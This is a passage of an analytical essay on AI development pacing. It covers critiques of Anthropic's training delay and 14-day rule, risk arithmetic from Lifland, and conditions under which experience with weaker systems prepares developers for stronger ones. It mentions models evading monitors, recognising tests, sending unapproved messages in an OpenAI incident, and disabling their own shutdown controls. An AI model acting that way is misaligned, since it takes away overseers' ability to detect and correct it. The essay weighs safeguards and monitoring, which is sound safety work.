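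Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The post accepts that the company moved something, because the prospectus for its share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new models throughout the autumn, so the delay cost it little in current sales.

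The same post criticises another new rule, under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research. The rule does give staff a short time in which they could find a problem before the model helps to build its successor. Fourteen days would not have been enough to catch the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI's staff first saw signs of it in late May and understood it only in July.

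Even a delay that everyone could verify might be too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, not one or two. If safety work removed a tenth of a 20 percent risk each year, six weeks would lower it only to 19.8 percent, compared with about 15 percent at the much faster pace Bostrom imagines for researchers who have just built the final system. Anthropic has not yet trained its next model, so it can't benefit from that faster pace during the delay.

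Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but calls even Anthropic's standard woefully inadequate. They disagree partly about how strongly success with today's systems predicts success with later ones, and more short pauses would not settle that question.

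### When a stage teaches

Experience with a weaker AI system prepares people for a stronger one only if they notice the weaker system's failures, survive them with limited harm, learn something that still holds for the stronger system, and act on what they learned.

Noticing a failure requires understanding it as well as recording it. OpenAI's staff saw unapproved messages in May, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the messages meant. A developer can measure how well it notices failures by planting some, for instance by giving its monitors records from a model trained to misbehave. If the monitors miss five of 20 planted failures, they probably miss a similar share of real failures of that kind, and perhaps a larger share of kinds nobody thought to plant.

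To keep failures bounded, developers need limits that hold even if the model behaves badly. They can cut its internet access, restrict the number of users and keep its shutdown controls out of its reach. Gans's case for learning through use would not apply to a system that could disable its own shutdown, even if few people used it.

Transfer is the hardest condition to check, because people learn whether a lesson carries over only when they reach the next system. They can still test their judgement along the way. Before training a new model, a developer could write down how often they expect it to evade the monitors and recognise tests, then compare those predictions with the results. A developer who is repeatedly wrong about small steps should not take a large one. A run of correct predictions would justify more confidence, though all of them would concern systems too weak to win a conflict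 with humans.

As with any wait, developers are more likely to act on a failure if they decide in advance which results will stop the next stage and who outside the company can confirm that a problem has been fixed.

Strength in the other conditions can't make up for a weak one. If the chances of noticing a failure, of the lesson transferring and of the developer acting on it are each 80 percent, and independent, the stage prepares people for that danger only about half the time (0.8^3). If the lesson has only a 30 percent chance of transferring, the figure can't exceed 30 percent, even with perfect monitoring and discipline. Boundedness matters in a different way, because an unbounded failure could leave nobody to learn from it, while failing the other conditions only means that people learn nothing from the stage.
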